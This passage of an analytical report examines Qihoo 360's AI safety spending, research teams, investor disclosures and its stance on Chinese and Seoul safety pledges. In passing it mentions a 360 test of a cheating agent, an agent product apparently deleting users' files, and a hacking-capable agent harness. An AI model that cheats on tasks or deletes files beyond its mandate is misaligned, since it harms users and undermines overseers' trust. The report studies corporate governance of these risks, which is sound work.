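If Zhou's warnings were meant to sell security products, there was little sign before 2026 that they worked. Security revenue fell 27% in 2024, partly because customers signed off fewer projects, and in 2025 it was still 18% lower than in 2023. Revenue from games and memberships grew by 571 million yuan in 2025, more than three times the increase in security revenue. But these figures leave out any benefit from the free security large model, and Tulongfeng and Nami Work came later.

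After staff and sales costs, 360's digital security subsidiary lost 283 million yuan on revenue of 892 million in 2024, while a subsidiary that sells internet advertising made a profit of 642 million. Subsidiaries trade with one another, so these figures are only a rough guide to each business's profits, but they fit Zhou's joke that advertising pays for security.

### Where the research money goes

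360 spends heavily on research and development for a company of its size, at 40% of revenue in 2024 and 37% in 2025. It reports this spending as a single total and does not list AI safety separately. Sales of its large-model guard are also hard to find because 360 counts the guard among its digital security products.

The total has hardly changed while Zhou's warnings have become more frequent. It rose by 3% in 2024 and 1% in 2025, then fell by 9% year on year in the first quarter of 2026. The company could have moved engineers to AI safety without changing the total. Full accounts for 2026, when loss of control became Zhou's main subject, will not appear until 2027.

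Even a serious research effort could be too small to notice in these accounts. Qihoo 360 had 3,444 research employees in 2024 and spent an average of about 930,000 yuan on each, including computing and other costs. At that rate, a team of 20 working only on loss of control over AI would cost about 19 million yuan a year, or 0.6% of the research budget.

360 could easily afford such a team. It had reserves of 25 billion yuan at the end of 2024, and in August 2026 Zhou proposed an interim dividend of about 350 million yuan, more than the company had earned in the half-year. Other shareholders could not easily stop him from funding the team, because he owns 5.35% of the shares and casts the votes of the parent company, which owns another 47.1%.

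360's accounts separate AI from security in one place, the list of projects funded by a 2020 share sale. The sale raised 4.84 billion yuan after costs. In 2022 the company cut the budget of an AI research centre from 1,158 million yuan to 178 million and raised the budget of a cybersecurity research centre from 515 million to 2,340 million, 13 times the AI centre's new budget. It completed the AI project in April 2025. By June 2026 it had spent 1,741 million on the security centre, including 385 million that year.

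The change shows which research 360 preferred when it had to choose, but shareholders approved it six months before ChatGPT came out, so it was not a judgement on language models. The original plans would have cost almost twice what the sale raised, so 360 had to cut something. It could also pay for AI from its ordinary research budget, and some of the security centre's money may have gone to AI tools for network defence.

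The same decision cancelled a planned "smart children's ecosystem" with a budget of 259 million yuan. Shareholders approved the decision in May 2022. Zhou later said the software on the children's watch that insulted Chinese people dated from the same month. The two may be unrelated, but cutting investment in products that customers still use can leave them with outdated software.

### The claim of 30 billion yuan

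Looking back on a decade of work at the 2024 security conference, Zhou said that 360 had invested nearly 30 billion yuan in cybersecurity research and development. Sun reports that Zhou said this was more than the industry's second- to tenth-largest companies had invested combined.

The 30 billion yuan figure is hard to accept, given 360's accounts, if "cybersecurity" has its usual meaning. From 2023 to 2025, the company spent 9.5 billion yuan on research of every kind, or about 3.2 billion a year. At that rate, it would take more than nine years to spend 30 billion on cybersecurity, even if no research money went to the browser, the search engine, cameras or Zhinao.

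Zhou may have counted all of 360's research as security research, included spending since the company's founding in 2005, or added other costs such as data centres. In any case, the figure is almost useless as a measure of spending on AI safety, because 360 had sold language models for only about a year when he gave it.

### Who does the work

Several groups share the work that 360 calls AI *anquan*:

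- **The digital security group** sells network defences and the large-model guard.
- **The digital intelligence group** (数智化集团), which 360 set up in the first half of 2024, develops Zhinao for companies and government bodies. It includes AI *anquan* in the package it designs for them.
- **The AI Security Lab** evaluates models and looks for flaws in the software around them.
- **The vulnerability research institute** searches for flaws in software, including agents.
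- **The Zhinao researchers and their colleagues at Qiyuan Tech** train models, and the Qiyuan team developed the switchable safety method.

None of these groups has loss of control as its stated main task, although the guard addresses part of it. Their sizes are unclear because 360 breaks down its research staff by education and age, not by subject. Of the 3,444 research staff, 16 had doctorates and 784 had master's degrees. 360 also claims to have more than 2,000 "core experts" in security, who would make up well over half of the research staff if they were all current research employees.

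The switchable-safety paper, the agent report and the supply-chain study together list about a dozen people from 360 and Qiyuan Tech, which is a minimum for the number involved. Most of them worked on software flaws.

### What 360 tells its investors

In its 2024 annual report, 360 Security Technology discusses hallucination, leaks of confidential data and hijacked agents as problems for the whole industry. It then lists six kinds of risk to its own business, but does not include harm caused by its own AI. The six are changing technology, competition, the loss of secrets and key staff, operations, brand and licences, and geopolitics.

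Such lists normally focus on money because they are for investors. But the watch incident of August 2024 was also a commercial problem, and the company did not mention it when discussing brand risk eight months later.

In the report, 360 also promises to work on AI *anquan* so that Chinese models remain "independent and controllable" (自主可控). In Chinese technology policy, this phrase usually means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, but it is easy to misread as meaning that people stay in control of AI systems.

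In 2024, 360's board had three committees, for strategy, audit, and nominations and pay. It had no safety committee. Many companies also do without one, but a safety committee might let someone other than the people selling a product delay its release.

### The pledge of December 2024

360 was one of the first 17 companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories promised to set up safety teams under a designated leader, test models before release, protect data, secure the software and hardware around AI, be open about their models' limits, and research the risks of new uses such as agents.

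Some of 360's later work fits these promises well. Its researchers found more than 20 flaws in open-source agent projects, and the TinyR1-S-8B team published the poor safety score of the model's "adhere" mode. But 15 months after promising to protect the software around its AI, 360 shipped a private key in the installer for Security Lobster. It is also unclear who the designated leader is.

The last promise is the closest to Zhou's warnings. Signatories agreed to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and to share their findings with the public. 360 has findings of this kind from its test of the cheating agent and its work on the lobster, but it has shared them mainly through Zhou's remarks to journalists.

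The pledge is voluntary and contains no deadlines or penalties. Companies must define "safety risk baselines", but they need not publish them or stop work when a model crosses one. China's binding rules have a different emphasis. Developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the government. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the registration process tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems.

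The pledge may still matter, because the alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. 任 and 杨 report that 360 is a deputy head of the alliance's safety governance committee, so it is well placed to influence any rules that follow.

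In July 2025, Chinese research institutions launched an expanded version of the pledge, which adds commitments on international cooperation and preventing risks from the most advanced AI. Secrss (2025) reports that the alliance's secretariat planned to work with signatories on disclosure and testing. Some companies, including DeepSeek, disclosed that month how they had carried out the first pledge, but it is unclear whether 360 was among them.

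### No frontier safety framework

Sixteen companies agreed to the main international pledge for AI companies in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess severe risks and which risks they consider intolerable.

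Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledge at the time, although Singer says the organisers had approached others. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies had joined by February 2025, but 360 does not appear to be among them. Singer finds that the Chinese and Seoul pledges share much of their wording, but only the Seoul pledge centres on red lines and what a company will do if it reaches them. He suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to encourage the AI industry.

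360 does not appear to have published its own frontier safety framework, a threshold at which it would stop developing a model, or any tests for dangerous capabilities. It lists two certificates that a Chinese software testing centre awarded its security large model in 2024, but does not say what the tests covered. *AI Safety in China* counts at least three government-backed Chinese institutes that publish safety tests for frontier AI.

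360 has a reasonable defence, because frontier frameworks are mainly for companies that train the most capable models, and Zhou has said that 360 will not compete in that field. When 360 builds on an Alibaba model, the model already contains most of the dangerous knowledge, and 360 cannot pause Alibaba's training. If a small company copied OpenAI's framework, the document might have no effect on its work.

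The defence is weaker for hacking, which many frontier frameworks treat as a dangerous capability. Tulongfeng came first on the CyberGym benchmark, and Zhou says its harness makes up for a weaker model. If he is right, 360 adds much of the capability itself, and the developer of the underlying model cannot test for it in advance. A short framework for Tulongfeng could set out who may use it, which computers it may reach, and what behaviour would make 360 shut it down.

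Agents need similar rules, no matter who trained the model inside them. 360 made one such decision when it left the lobster out of Nami Work, but that was three months after it released Security Lobster to the public. If 360 had set a limit on deleted files before the launch, its engineers would have had a clear reason to hold the product back, and customers could have checked whether the company kept to the limit.
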